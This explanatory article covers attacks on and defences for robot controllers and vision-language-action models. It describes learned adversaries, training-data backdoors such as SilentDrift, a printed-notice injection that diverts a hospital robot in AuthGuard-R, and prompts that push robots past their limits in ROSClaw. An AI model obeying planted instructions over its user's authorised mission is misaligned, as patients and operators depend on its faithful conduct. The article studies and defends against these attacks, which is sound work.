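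Ordinary tests can miss such sequences. On a simpler walking controller, the researchers tried four standard tests with constant, random or sudden pushes of up to 100 newtons, and none caused a failure in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made the same robot fall every time. The researchers then asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple it in simulation. The volunteers used a joystick to apply pushes and send false sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds against those three, compared with 1.38 seconds against an adversary limited to five changes per second. This comparison is slightly unfair to the volunteers because the adversary had trained at length beforehand.

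The danger of a command also depends on when and where the robot receives it. In another simulation, the adversary turned the robot and brought it to the edge of some stairs before making it fall. On flat ground, it skipped the turn. Turning is harmless by itself, but here it put the robot in a state where later commands were more dangerous. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) adds that a walking robot is less stable in parts of its stride, so a smaller disturbance might be enough if timed to those parts. The ANYmal adversary received information about the stride, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how much the timing contributed.

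Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, using the same limits on commands and orientation errors. Its conventional controller calculates each movement from a model of the robot's physics.

### Half a metre on one image

ANYmal's controller responds to new sensor readings 50 times a second, but many VLAs work through much of an action chunk before they use a new image. If a robot performs a whole chunk of 50 actions at 50 actions per second, the policy cannot respond to anything new for one second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot moves half a metre in that time, and a child's hand can enter its path. The motors still respond to their own sensors, and a separate safety system may stop the robot, but the policy cannot change the robot's actions until the chunk ends.

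Most robots execute only part of each chunk. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), π0.5 generates 50 actions at a time, but a designer can choose to execute fewer. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calls the number executed the execution horizon. It says a longer horizon can make movement smoother and means running the model less often, but the robot reacts more slowly to changes around it. The table applies the same speed of 0.5 metres per second to two settings from *π0* (2024), the paper that introduced that model, and to the arm in *Keypose or Dense?*, assuming one command per step.

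| Setting | Actions per image | Time | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chunk in the example | 50 | 1.0 s | 50 cm |
| π0, robots with 50 commands per second | 25 | 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| π0, arms with 20 commands per second | 16 | 0.8 s | 40 cm |
| *Keypose or Dense?* | 8 | 0.4 s | 20 cm |

The arms with the slower command rate execute fewer actions per image than the other π0 robots but travel further, so the number of actions alone is a poor measure of the risk. Computing time adds to the delay. The humanoid model in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 actions and executes eight before taking a new image, and each prediction takes about 0.14 seconds. A robot moving at the same speed during that time would cover another 7 centimetres.

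### Drift inside a chunk

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that exploits this gap. The attacker tampers with a small part of the training data but cannot see or change the model itself. When a chosen visual trigger later appears, the robot drifts slightly off course and narrowly misses its target. In the paper's example, an error of 1 millimetre per action adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions. Xu and colleagues designed the drift to resemble ordinary motion, so a check that looks only for sudden movements may miss it.

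The attack was tested in LIBERO on π0 and a smaller model, VLA-Adapter. Without the trigger, the models with the backdoor completed 92.4% and 95.3% of their tasks, about one percentage point less than versions without the backdoor. The reported attack success rates, 92.7% and 93.2%, are the share of this success that is lost when the trigger is present, so the robots still completed between 6% and 7% of their tasks. A failure means a missed object in a simulator, and the study does not measure collisions or injuries.

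The attack's success rose substantially when Xu and colleagues went from one action per prediction to four, then levelled off with longer chunks. But the figure of 5 centimetres assumes that the robot carries out all 50 actions. If it executes only eight before taking a new image, the same error per action adds up to 8 millimetres. An uncorrupted policy might then correct the drift, but a policy with a backdoor may add to it for as long as the trigger stays in view.

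Even an uncorrupted policy may be bad at correcting deviations. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly altered one action in a simulated task and compared the resulting movement with an undisturbed one. The tests covered twelve tasks, from lifting an object to opening a kitchen cabinet, and a very large number of starting states. Goyal counted a state as amplifying if the gap between the two movements at least doubled over the measured period, and as contracting if it at least halved, provided the trend was distinguishable from chance. The table shows four of the tasks, with the robot replaying recorded human or computer-generated demonstrations.

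| Task | Amplifying over 8 steps | Amplifying over 24 steps | Contracting over 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 69.7% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Hanging a tool | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.4% |
| Making coffee | 42.0% | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| Opening a cabinet | 74.4% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Errors often grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so the early growth rate should not be extrapolated over a whole chunk, but they seldom shrank. When Goyal let the policy take a new observation at every step, the growth often stopped, but errors clearly contracted in only 3 to 88 states per task. One likely reason is that most of these policies were trained only on good demonstrations, which rarely include recovery from a mistake.

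Goyal argues that a very short chunk can end while an error is still growing, so shorter chunks are not automatically safer. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Goyal introduced one small random error and then left the robot alone, while an attacker can add a new error at every step. The opening arithmetic is still a reasonable first estimate for such an attack, though the policy's weak corrections reduce the total somewhat.

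Both studies took place in simulation. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested a different kind of backdoor on two real robot arms that sorted screws and packed small parts. With the trigger present, the robot opened its gripper while lifting an object and dropped it, in as many as ten out of ten attempts on one arm. Opening the gripper is a normal action when the object is above the tray, but here it was harmful because it happened halfway through the lift. Without the trigger, the robot completed up to ten out of ten tasks. The test was small, but it shows that a backdoor can work on real industrial machines.

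### Harmless skills in a harmful order

The same problem arises when a robot chooses from a menu of named skills. A household robot might be able to unplug a toaster and to scrape out its crumbs with a knife. Unplugging the toaster first makes this ordinary cleaning, but scraping first pushes metal into a live appliance. Both plans use the same skills and objects, so a list of forbidden skills cannot block the dangerous plan without also blocking the safe one.

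Actions done in a safe order can still cause harm in the wrong setting. Mopping the hallway is a useful chore at noon, but it may cause a fall if a resident with poor eyesight is about to walk to the bathroom. The detergent plan in *PROTEA* has both an unsafe order and an unsafe setting.

Designers cannot test every plan. A robot with 20 skills has 20¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, about ten trillion, before counting the objects each skill might use. They also cannot rely on the planner to notice the danger. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) finds that language models have limited ability to predict the physical consequences of actions that look harmless individually. Liu and colleagues warn that checks on single actions may miss a risk that develops over a long task.

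A series of actions can also do harm even when every action is physically safe. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that should take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice saying the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The robot drives there at a normal speed, hits nobody and hands over the package. A collision check would not flag any of this, but a patient near Station 101 may be waiting for the medicine.

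In preliminary tests, Chepuri and Srivastava tried to divert two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, from missions a user had authorised. The models followed the false instruction in 109 of 240 trials, and a separate check against the signed mission rejected all 109 resulting actions. Both models are fairly small and have been overtaken by newer ones, and the trials tested planned actions without running them on a robot, so the rate for a current delivery robot could be quite different. The example doesn't depend on that rate, because the robot could not have worked out which nurse station the user meant from limits on speed, force or distance.

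## How handling edge actions differs from skill at ordinary tasks

A hospital that wants to buy a delivery robot will probably ask how often it completes its deliveries. The answer is the robot's task competence, an average over the situations it normally meets. If D stands for those situations and π for the policy, then

competence(π) = average of success(π, s) over situations s in D

Someone worried about attacks needs a different number, the most harm that an attacker can bring about:

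worst case(π) = maximum of harm(π, a) over attacks a in A

Here A is the set of things the attacker can do, such as moving objects or sending speed commands. A rare event barely changes an average, but it sets the maximum if an attacker can cause it. The formulas also measure different things, since a success rate counts a dropped parcel and a broken wrist as one failure each.

### Rare in a test, common under attack

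Suppose a robot arm makes a dangerous movement about once in 100,000 steps. A benchmark of 500 trials with 200 steps each contains 100,000 steps, so the movement should appear about once, with a 37% chance that it never appears. One occurrence can ruin at most one trial, which lowers the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. That drop is too small to detect by comparing scores, because a success rate of 95% measured over 500 trials has a margin of error of about two points either way.

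The score is misleading even without an attacker. At ten steps per second, a robot takes 100,000 steps in less than three hours, so in constant use it would make the movement eight or nine times a day.

How much more often an attacker can cause a dangerous movement depends on why the movement is rare. If it happens purely by chance, the attacker may have little to exploit. But suppose the policy makes the movement whenever a glass stands behind a mug, an arrangement it meets in one task out of 500. An attacker who can move the glass can make the movement happen in every task. The policy hasn't changed, and its benchmark score stays the same because the benchmark still uses ordinary scenes. For security, the important number is how often the policy acts dangerously once the triggering situation exists.

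### The same action in a dangerous scene

Liu and colleagues measured something close to this in *EnvTrap* (November 2026), using 143 templates for its safe, trap and control scenes. The traps include falling objects, collisions, poor grips, and unsuitable materials in a microwave. Before accepting a template, the researchers checked that the trap stayed stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot did nothing, and that the same sequence of actions was harmful in the trap scene but harmless in the safe and control scenes.

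The tests covered five action policies and two world models, which predict how a scene will change. The last column shows how often a model chose the same action in the safe and trap scenes.

| Model | Success in safe scenes | Hazard in trap scenes | Hazard in control scenes | Identical actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 84.3% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
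| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 85.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 87.1% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 85.9% | 83.6% | 0.5% | 86.1% |

On average, the models performed their usual action in 83.6% of traps and 85.9% of safe scenes, which is close to what would happen if they took no account of the hazard. The low rate in the control scenes, which look as odd as the traps, shows that appearance did not cause the harm. Poor object recognition did not cause it either, since every model identified the right object every time. On a sample of 30 scenes, people told hazardous from harmless with 95.7% accuracy.

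Models that were better at ordinary tasks were not clearly better at avoiding traps. π0 did best in safe scenes and triggered the most traps, but RDT came second in safe scenes and triggered the fewest. Seven models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. A low hazard rate alone is also weak evidence of safety, because a robot that never moved would trigger no traps.

These results concern ordinary actions repeated in dangerous states. The same movements completed the task elsewhere, so the experiment gives little evidence about commands at the ends of their numeric ranges. The 83.6% figure is also not an estimate of how often household robots cause accidents, since the researchers designed every trap to make the usual action harmful. The same pattern appeared on real robots, where OpenVLA and π0 each performed 60 trials per type of scene.

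### A proved limit with little practical force

A robot might fail under attack because competence and robustness draw on the same limited resource. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, tries to prove a limit of this kind for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

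Tai defines capability as the information that the policy's action A gives about an expert's action A* in the same situation. Robustness is the information that the policy's normal action gives about its action under attack, Ã, minus any information that the normal action gives about the attacker's change to the image, δ. If X is the original observation and X̃ the altered one, the bound is

I(A*; A) + [I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

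Capability plus robustness cannot exceed the uncertainty about what the expert would do plus the information the altered image retains about the original.

The bound is the sum of two limits. First, an action cannot contain more information about the expert's choice than the entropy of that choice, so capability is at most H(A*). Second, processing an image cannot add information, so the normal and attacked actions cannot share more information than the two images do.

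The bound assumes that the attacker changes only what the policy observes, and that the policy's action depends only on that observation and independent randomness. The number of possible actions must be finite, so continuous movements have to be rounded. The correct action must also stay the same under attack. The bound therefore doesn't cover tampered training data, backdoors or the *EnvTrap* scenes, where moving an object changes what the robot ought to do.

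Tai checked the bound on OpenVLA in LIBERO and found no violations. With changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, the right-hand side averaged about 3,927 nats, while measured capability and robustness together came to about 7.8, leaving more than 99% of the bound unused (Tai calls this slack). A designer cannot use a bound this loose to tell whether the next improvement in robustness will reduce competence.

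A tighter version uses the features that the model's vision component extracts, which reduces the total to between 86 and 142 nats. Seven numbers with 256 values each can carry at most 7 × ln 256, or 38.8 nats, and the uncertainty about the expert's action was at most about 27 nats. Capability and robustness together therefore cannot exceed about 66 nats in this action format, which is still below the tighter total.

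Tai's proof sets separate upper limits on capability and robustness and then adds them, so a policy could still reach both limits. Tai describes an idealised policy that does. The proof therefore does not support Tai's further conclusion that any change to a model's design must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget.

Mutual information is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attack makes a robot move in exactly the opposite direction every time. The normal action then predicts the attacked one perfectly, so the robot could score as highly for robustness as one that the attack did not affect. There may still be a trade-off between competence and robustness, but showing it requires experiments.

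### When full force is the right choice

A critic could reasonably object to the distinction between competence and security, arguing that choosing well at the edges is part of being good at the job. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and about 24 metres if it brakes half as hard. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, only the harder braking, an extreme action, stops the car in time. A driver who never brakes fully, even out of caution, is therefore less competent.

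Control theory supports this view. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, studied controllers that use only the smallest and largest permitted values, a method known as bang-bang control. Suppose a command a can lie between −1 and 1, its effect on the machine's motion is proportional to its size, and k measures how much a positive push improves the later outcome. At each moment the best command maximises

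k × a − cost(a)

If k is 0.6 and effort isn't penalized, the best command is 1, the upper limit. The same is true for any positive k, however small, and for any negative k the best command is −1. If k is 0.6 and the penalty is the size of the command, |a|, the best command is 0, because the penalty outweighs the benefit of the push. If the penalty is a², the best command is 0.3. So whether a good controller uses extreme commands depends largely on whether its designers penalized effort.

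Seyde and colleagues used four learning algorithms to train agents to control simulated machines, including walking figures and a four-legged robot. Agents that could set each motor only to its minimum or maximum generally did about as well as unrestricted agents, and they coped about equally well with delayed, noisy or missing sensor readings. Many of the unrestricted agents had learned to use the extremes anyway. When they had to swing a pole upright and balance it, they used full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

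The restricted agents did worse when the task penalised effort, partly because they could not make small corrections once the pole was upright. Seyde and colleagues warn that constant switching between extremes can damage real machines. Penalising large or abrupt commands reduced the switching, but it made the simulated robots only slightly more robust and sometimes worsened their task performance.

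An extreme command is thus weak evidence of an attack. A check that rejected every maximum value would keep interrupting some competent controllers and would prevent full braking when a child steps into the road. If the critic is right that handling edge actions is a skill, robots should be able to learn it by practising in dangerous situations.

### Practising against an adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained agents whose actions an adversary could partly control. The agent chooses an action a to maximise its total reward, and the adversary chooses ā to minimise it. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the machine always performs a mixture:

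executed action = (1 − α)a + αā

With α at 0.1, if the agent chooses 0.2 and the adversary chooses −1, the machine performs 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. If the agent chooses full force, 1, the adversary can reduce it to 0.8, so the agent has to learn not to depend on the last fifth of its strength. The researchers compare the first version to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the second to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

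A later theoretical paper, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), defines a policy's value in such settings as its expected reward under the worst policy in a set around it. In Tessler's method, α sets the size of that set. Training must fail against an attacker who has taken over the whole command link, as was possible with the Vision 60, because α is then 1 and the agent's own choice no longer affects the movement.

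In most of the simulated tasks, both versions beat ordinary training, often even without any disturbance. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary keeps the agent from relying too heavily on exact conditions. On the pole-balancing task, however, the first version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn. Giving the adversary more training relative to the agent also lowered performance.

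The main tests changed the robot's weight or replaced some of its actions with random ones. They did not include a new adversary trained against the finished agent, so the results are better evidence of resistance to accidents than to attackers. The mathematical guarantees for the first version also do not apply to the neural networks used in the experiments.

### Attacking the retrained robot

Shi and colleagues used their first adversaries to improve ANYmal's walking controller, then trained new ones. To improve the controller, they continued its training in simulation, with a 5% chance that the robot would meet the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks could make a robot overcautious.

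After the retraining, a new adversary failed both in simulation and on the real robot, where an operator also pushed the machine. It failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, although 3 degrees had been enough for an attack to succeed before. The retrained robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard, where the original quickly lost it. These gains came with almost no loss of skill at the robot's ordinary task, as its average error in following speed commands on four kinds of simulated terrain changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

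A simpler controller gave a less reassuring result. The first adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction, and the robot was then retrained on those attacks. A second adversary that could push from either side toppled it again, mostly by pushing in the direction missing from the retraining. In a related experiment, a second round of retraining made the robot much harder to topple from both sides.

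Retraining can fix the weakness an attack revealed but leave a similar one. Each search usually settled on a single way to topple the robot, and Shi and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. The failed attack on ANYmal is good evidence that the robot improved, but a different kind of disturbance, such as false terrain readings, might still work.

A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them. However, a learned adversary with the same maximum force could still make it fall.

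### Robustness training for VLAs

Most VLAs learn from fixed recordings and do not practise against an opponent. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 disturbances to the models' images, instructions, surroundings and actions, and found that changes to actions did the most harm. Action noise at 2.5% of the maximum level reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise at 5% made it fail completely. The paper suggests that one wrong movement takes the robot to a position missing from its recordings, where it makes further mistakes. In theory, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error, whereas for agents that learn by trial and error it would only double.

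The proposed remedy searches for the small change to each recorded action that most increases the model's training error, then trains the model on both the original and the altered action. It also trains the model to give the same action when an image or instruction changes in ways that should not matter, concentrating on whichever disturbance is currently most harmful. This raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA across all 17 disturbances. On a real arm with 100 demonstrations, its success rate was 30 percentage points higher than π0's.

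Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not automatically carry over to others. BYOVLA, an earlier method designed for visual disturbances, improved results on those by an average of 4.0 points but did not improve results on the rest. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) criticises most training in this area for presenting a predefined set of disturbances all at once, as if robustness were a fixed target, and an attacker has no reason to use only disturbances from that set.

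Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested what happens when the attacker adapts. They placed adversarial patches in the images from both of a simulated robot's cameras and trained OpenVLA-OFT to resist them. As a shortcut, they also took the changes that such training had made to the vision components of models for two other task suites, combined them, and added them to a model that had never trained against attacks. The table shows success rates over 500 runs each.

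| Task suite and training | No attack | Patches made for the original model | Patches remade for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, original | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, trained on attacks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, borrowed changes | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, original | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, trained on attacks | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, borrowed changes | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

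The first column is nearly constant within each suite, while the others vary widely. A buyer who saw only the results without an attack could not tell the vulnerable models from those trained to resist it. The table also supports the critic, because models could learn to resist this attack, doing so lowered ordinary success by less than one percentage point, and the resistance carried over to other tasks.

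But much of the gain on the Long suite disappeared when the attacker made new patches for the trained model. A different kind of attack did even more damage. On the older OpenVLA, training raised success from 0% to 60.4% against the patches used in training, but only to 2.8% against patches designed to disrupt the model's attention. Another training method reached 74.6% and 73.0% against the same two attacks, so training can protect against both. With printed patches and a real arm, the borrowed changes raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%, so the robot still failed more than half the time.

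### Keeping an action and changing it

Training against patches teaches a model to keep its action when the picture changes. A different paper with the same name as Guo's, *RobustVLA* (2025), pursues a similar aim through reinforcement learning that penalises large changes in a model's output after small changes in its input. This is useful if the change is a coloured square on the table, but in *EnvTrap*, keeping the usual action causes the harm. A small visible difference, such as a child's fingers at the edge of a drawer, may require a completely different action. Training for steadiness could therefore make a robot worse at noticing such hazards, unless the training examples show which changes should alter its action.

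Teaching a policy this distinction directly has proved difficult. Liu and colleagues trained a VLA on examples of defensive behaviour, but it still triggered 49.3% of the traps and completed only 37.9% of the tasks in safe scenes. They got much better results by leaving the policy unchanged and training a separate vision-language model to predict the consequences of each proposed action. If this model predicts harm, the system blocks the action and the robot makes a new plan. With this guard, OpenVLA and π0 together triggered 7.1% of the traps and completed 81.8% of the tasks in safe scenes.

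The guard lowered the hazard rate of π0, the most competent policy, from 92.9% to 4.3%, but it also lowered π0's success rate in safe scenes from 95.7% to 86.4%. On templates left out of the guard's training, hazard rates for all five action policies stayed between 5.7% and 10.7%.

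## Checking each action before it runs

The guard that kept π0 and OpenVLA out of most of the *EnvTrap* hazards is one kind of validator. A validator takes the current state s of the robot and its surroundings, together with a proposed action a, and gives one of three results:

V(s, a) = accept a, replace it with a safer action a′, or reject it

When the validator rejects an action, the robot runs its fallback action or the policy proposes another. Because the validator takes the state as an input, it can allow full speed in an empty corridor and reject it beside a child. An attacker who can send commands straight to the motor controller bypasses any check placed before the controller.

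### From format to stopping distance

The first check compares the command against the rules of the action format, and the skill it names against a list of skills the robot may use for its current job. It catches strings that don't decode to any movement, which can happen with FAST, and special actions that the job never requires. If a delivery robot has no reason to change its own controller gains, its designers can leave that command off the list.

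Software can also enforce the format while a language model is still writing the command. At each step, it blocks any token that couldn't continue a valid command, as *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Such rules can also improve the model's performance. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applied them to both the syntax and the order of actions in household plans. With them, Llama 3 8B beat every model on a public leaderboard for VirtualHome, including a version of Llama 3 eight times its size. However, a list of skills can't rule out risky combinations, as the toaster example showed.

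A numeric range check needs a limit for each parameter in physical units. Edge actions lie within the range the interface accepts, so the check catches them only if the validator's limits are stricter, such as 0.3 metres per second near people when the interface accepts up to 1.5. Separate limits can also miss the combined effect of several parameters. A drone limited to 1 metre per second along each of three axes can fly diagonally at √3, or about 1.7, metres per second unless the validator also limits overall speed. The documented range may itself be wrong, as the drone studies showed.

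To limit how quickly commands change, the validator also needs the previous command and its time. Suppose a robot moving forward at 0.5 metres per second receives a command to move backward at the same speed 0.05 seconds later. Both speeds are modest, but the change requires an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity. This check catches the abrupt reversals that some attacks produce. It has to make an exception for emergency braking, and it misses slow drift, where each command differs only slightly from the last.

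Checking joint limits and reachability requires the arm's geometry and its current joint angles. An ordinary hand speed can require an extreme joint speed. For example, suppose an arm with two 40-centimetre links is commanded to move its hand straight outward at 10 centimetres per second. If the elbow is bent at 90 degrees, it has to turn at 0.35 radians per second. If the elbow is only 5 degrees from straight, it has to turn at 5.7 radians per second, 16 times as fast. A range check on the hand's speed would give the same result for both commands.

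The last check, for collisions, needs the most data: the distance to the nearest person or object, the robot's speed, its reaction time and its braking strength. If the robot moves at speed v, reacts after time t and then brakes at rate b, it can stop within a distance d when

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Suppose a person stands 0.5 metres away, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is about 1.23 metres per second. A fixed limit of 1.5 would allow a command for 1.4, but at that speed the robot needs 0.63 metres to stop, so it would hit the person at about 0.7 metres per second.

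A check that looks only at the next movement can miss a collision that is already unavoidable. Suppose a robot is 50 centimetres from a person and moving towards them at 1.4 metres per second, too fast to avoid hitting them. At 20 commands per second, it travels only 7 centimetres before the next command, so it would still be 43 centimetres away and the movement would pass the check. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem in vision-language-action models (VLAs) by choosing actions that also leave the robot a safe way to continue.

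The safe speed drops to 0.82 metres per second if the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, the length of the action chunk in *Keypose or Dense?*. The formula assumes that the person stands still. A robot moving at 1.23 metres per second takes 0.71 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking toward it at 1 metre per second covers more than the whole half metre.

### Slowing down near an obstacle

A validator that only accepts or rejects would let the robot approach at full speed until it crossed some threshold, then refuse the next command. A control barrier function makes the change gradual. It is a measure h of the distance from danger, positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The validator allows an action only if the margin shrinks no faster than a fixed multiple α of what is left:

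dh/dt ≥ −α × h

With 0.3 metres of margin and an α of 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. If the policy outputs 1.0 metres per second, the validator cuts it to 0.6. At a margin of 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. A robot that starts with 0.3 metres of margin and always moves at the limit has about 4 centimetres left after one second, and in theory never uses up the margin.

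From the actions that satisfy the condition, the validator selects the one closest to the policy's output. Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of 1.0 metre per second toward a vase and 0.5 sideways. The smallest correction reduces the speed toward the vase to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can curve around the vase and continue its task. A full stop would also have cancelled the sideways movement.

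The correction preserves an attacker's request just as closely. If a patch makes the robot carry a cup to the wrong table, the barrier will keep the robot from hitting furniture but won't stop it from delivering the cup there.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Control barrier functions come with a proof that a robot that starts in a safe state will stay in one. The proof has conditions. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) sets out those for a related safety layer. The software must know the robot's state, and it must have a formula for the constraint. It also needs a model of the robot's motion in which the effect of a command is proportional to its size:

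ds/dt = f(s) + G(s) × a

Here f describes how the state changes without a command, and G describes how strongly each command affects it. The paper argues that this is less restrictive than it looks, because most tasks so far need only the geometry of the arm's motion, which the control software already has.

The interval between checks also matters. If the robot moves at 0.6 metres per second for 0.4 seconds before the next check, it travels 24 of the 30 centimetres available. After 0.6 seconds, it would have travelled 36 centimetres and hit the obstacle, although its speed was within the limit when the validator approved it. In this simple case, α times the interval between checks has to stay below one to prevent a collision.

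The motors must also be able to slow the robot as fast as the speed limit falls, which requires a deceleration of α times the speed. At 0.6 metres per second and an α of 2, that is 1.2 metres per second squared, which the brakes in the earlier example can achieve. At the same margin, an α of 10 would allow 3 metres per second but require a deceleration of 30 metres per second squared. A designer who raises α to let the robot move faster at a given margin is therefore assuming much better brakes.

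### Four recent systems

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a control barrier function to π0.5. In robots that navigate indoors, *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) removed the actions that would break a rule, and the policy chose from the rest. *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model to score several candidate actions and ran the one with the highest score. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) checked the commands that general-purpose language models sent to wheeled and legged robots.

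| System | Safety result | Task success | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA | Runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9% | Rose from 57.8% to 67.5% | 0.36 milliseconds per step |
| SafeDec, strict version | Runs that kept the rule rose from 76.8% to 100% | Fell from 80.9% to 73.9% | About 0.01 milliseconds per step |
| RoVer | Not measured | Rose from 72.9% to 88.6% on a real robot | 93 milliseconds for 10 candidates |
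| ROSClaw | No command beyond its limits ran | No comparison without the validator | Not reported |

The SafeDec figures are averages over three policies and three rules. Each study used different robots, tasks and measures of safety, so the rows are not a ranking.

#### Collisions despite a proof

In VLSA, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the single obstacle most likely to get in the way. Depth cameras measure that obstacle, and the software fits one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it and another around the robot's hand. The gap between the ellipsoids is h. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand.

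Yet 31% of the guarded runs still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to the steps before the correction. The model sometimes named the wrong obstacle or got its position wrong. To remove stray readings, the software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can cut off part of a real object. The barrier protects only the hand, so the elbow may still hit something. These failures don't contradict the proof, but a buyer who heard only about the proof would expect collisions in far fewer than three in ten runs. An attacker who can mislead the cameras could cause the same failures.

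The tests covered 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects placed near the target or in the robot's path. Task success rose because the unguarded robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it was looking for. On the Long suite, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy may not recover. Hu and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, but the paper gives no collision rates for it.

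The reported delay can't include the whole system either, because no large vision-language model can identify an obstacle in a third of a millisecond. It covers only the correction, which has to run at every step.

#### Forbidding an action or discouraging it

SafeDec works on policies that choose from a short list of movements, such as going forward or turning. It predicts where each movement would take the robot, and the strict version sets a movement's probability to zero if it would break the rule. Suppose a forbidden area lies ahead, and a policy gives 60% to going forward, 30% to stepping left and 10% to turning. Removing the forward movement raises the other two to 75% and 25%, so the robot most likely steps left.

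The rules can depend on the robot's history. One forbids entering an area before visiting another, and one forbids returning to an area the robot has left. A milder version of SafeDec leaves every movement possible but raises the probability of those that keep the robot further from breaking the rule. Kapoor and colleagues compared both versions with an older approach, which replaces a bad choice after the policy has made it with a default such as turning on the spot.

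| Method | Runs that kept the rule | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Replace a bad choice with a default | 100% | 71.3% |
| Remove bad choices beforehand | 100% | 73.9% |
| Discourage bad choices | 91.6% | 78.4% |

Removing bad choices beforehand did slightly better than replacing them, probably because the robot then takes the policy's next-ranked movement instead of one unrelated to its task. The milder version, which only makes forbidden movements less likely, looks like a good compromise for preventing accidents but is a weaker defence against attackers. If a patch made the policy almost certain to choose a forbidden movement, the robot could still make that movement, which it couldn't do if the probability were fixed at zero. Kapoor and colleagues did not test attacks.

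The figure of 100% also depends on a simple model of how the robot moves and on accurate knowledge of where it is. Adding random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step reduced satisfaction only a little. In a separate test with fragile and dangerous objects, the strict version cut the safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 for a policy already trained for safety. All of these tests took place in simulation.

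The method needs a list of possible actions with their probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to a VLA that outputs continuous movements. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) takes a related approach and derives a formula for the smallest change to a model's action probabilities that achieves a chosen level of compliance with such rules.

#### Different models, different burdens

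ROSClaw has the simplest validator of the four. In the main tests, the validator limited a small wheeled robot to 1.0 metre per second and a turning rate of 1.5 radians per second, and allowed only listed commands. It blocked every attempt to change the robot's settings. When it rejects a command, it returns the reason to the language model, which can then try something else.

Cardenas and colleagues gave each of four models 100 prompts that urged the robot to break its limits, for example by going as fast as possible. They counted how many prompts led to at least one blocked command.

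| Model | Prompts with a blocked command | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 66.8% |

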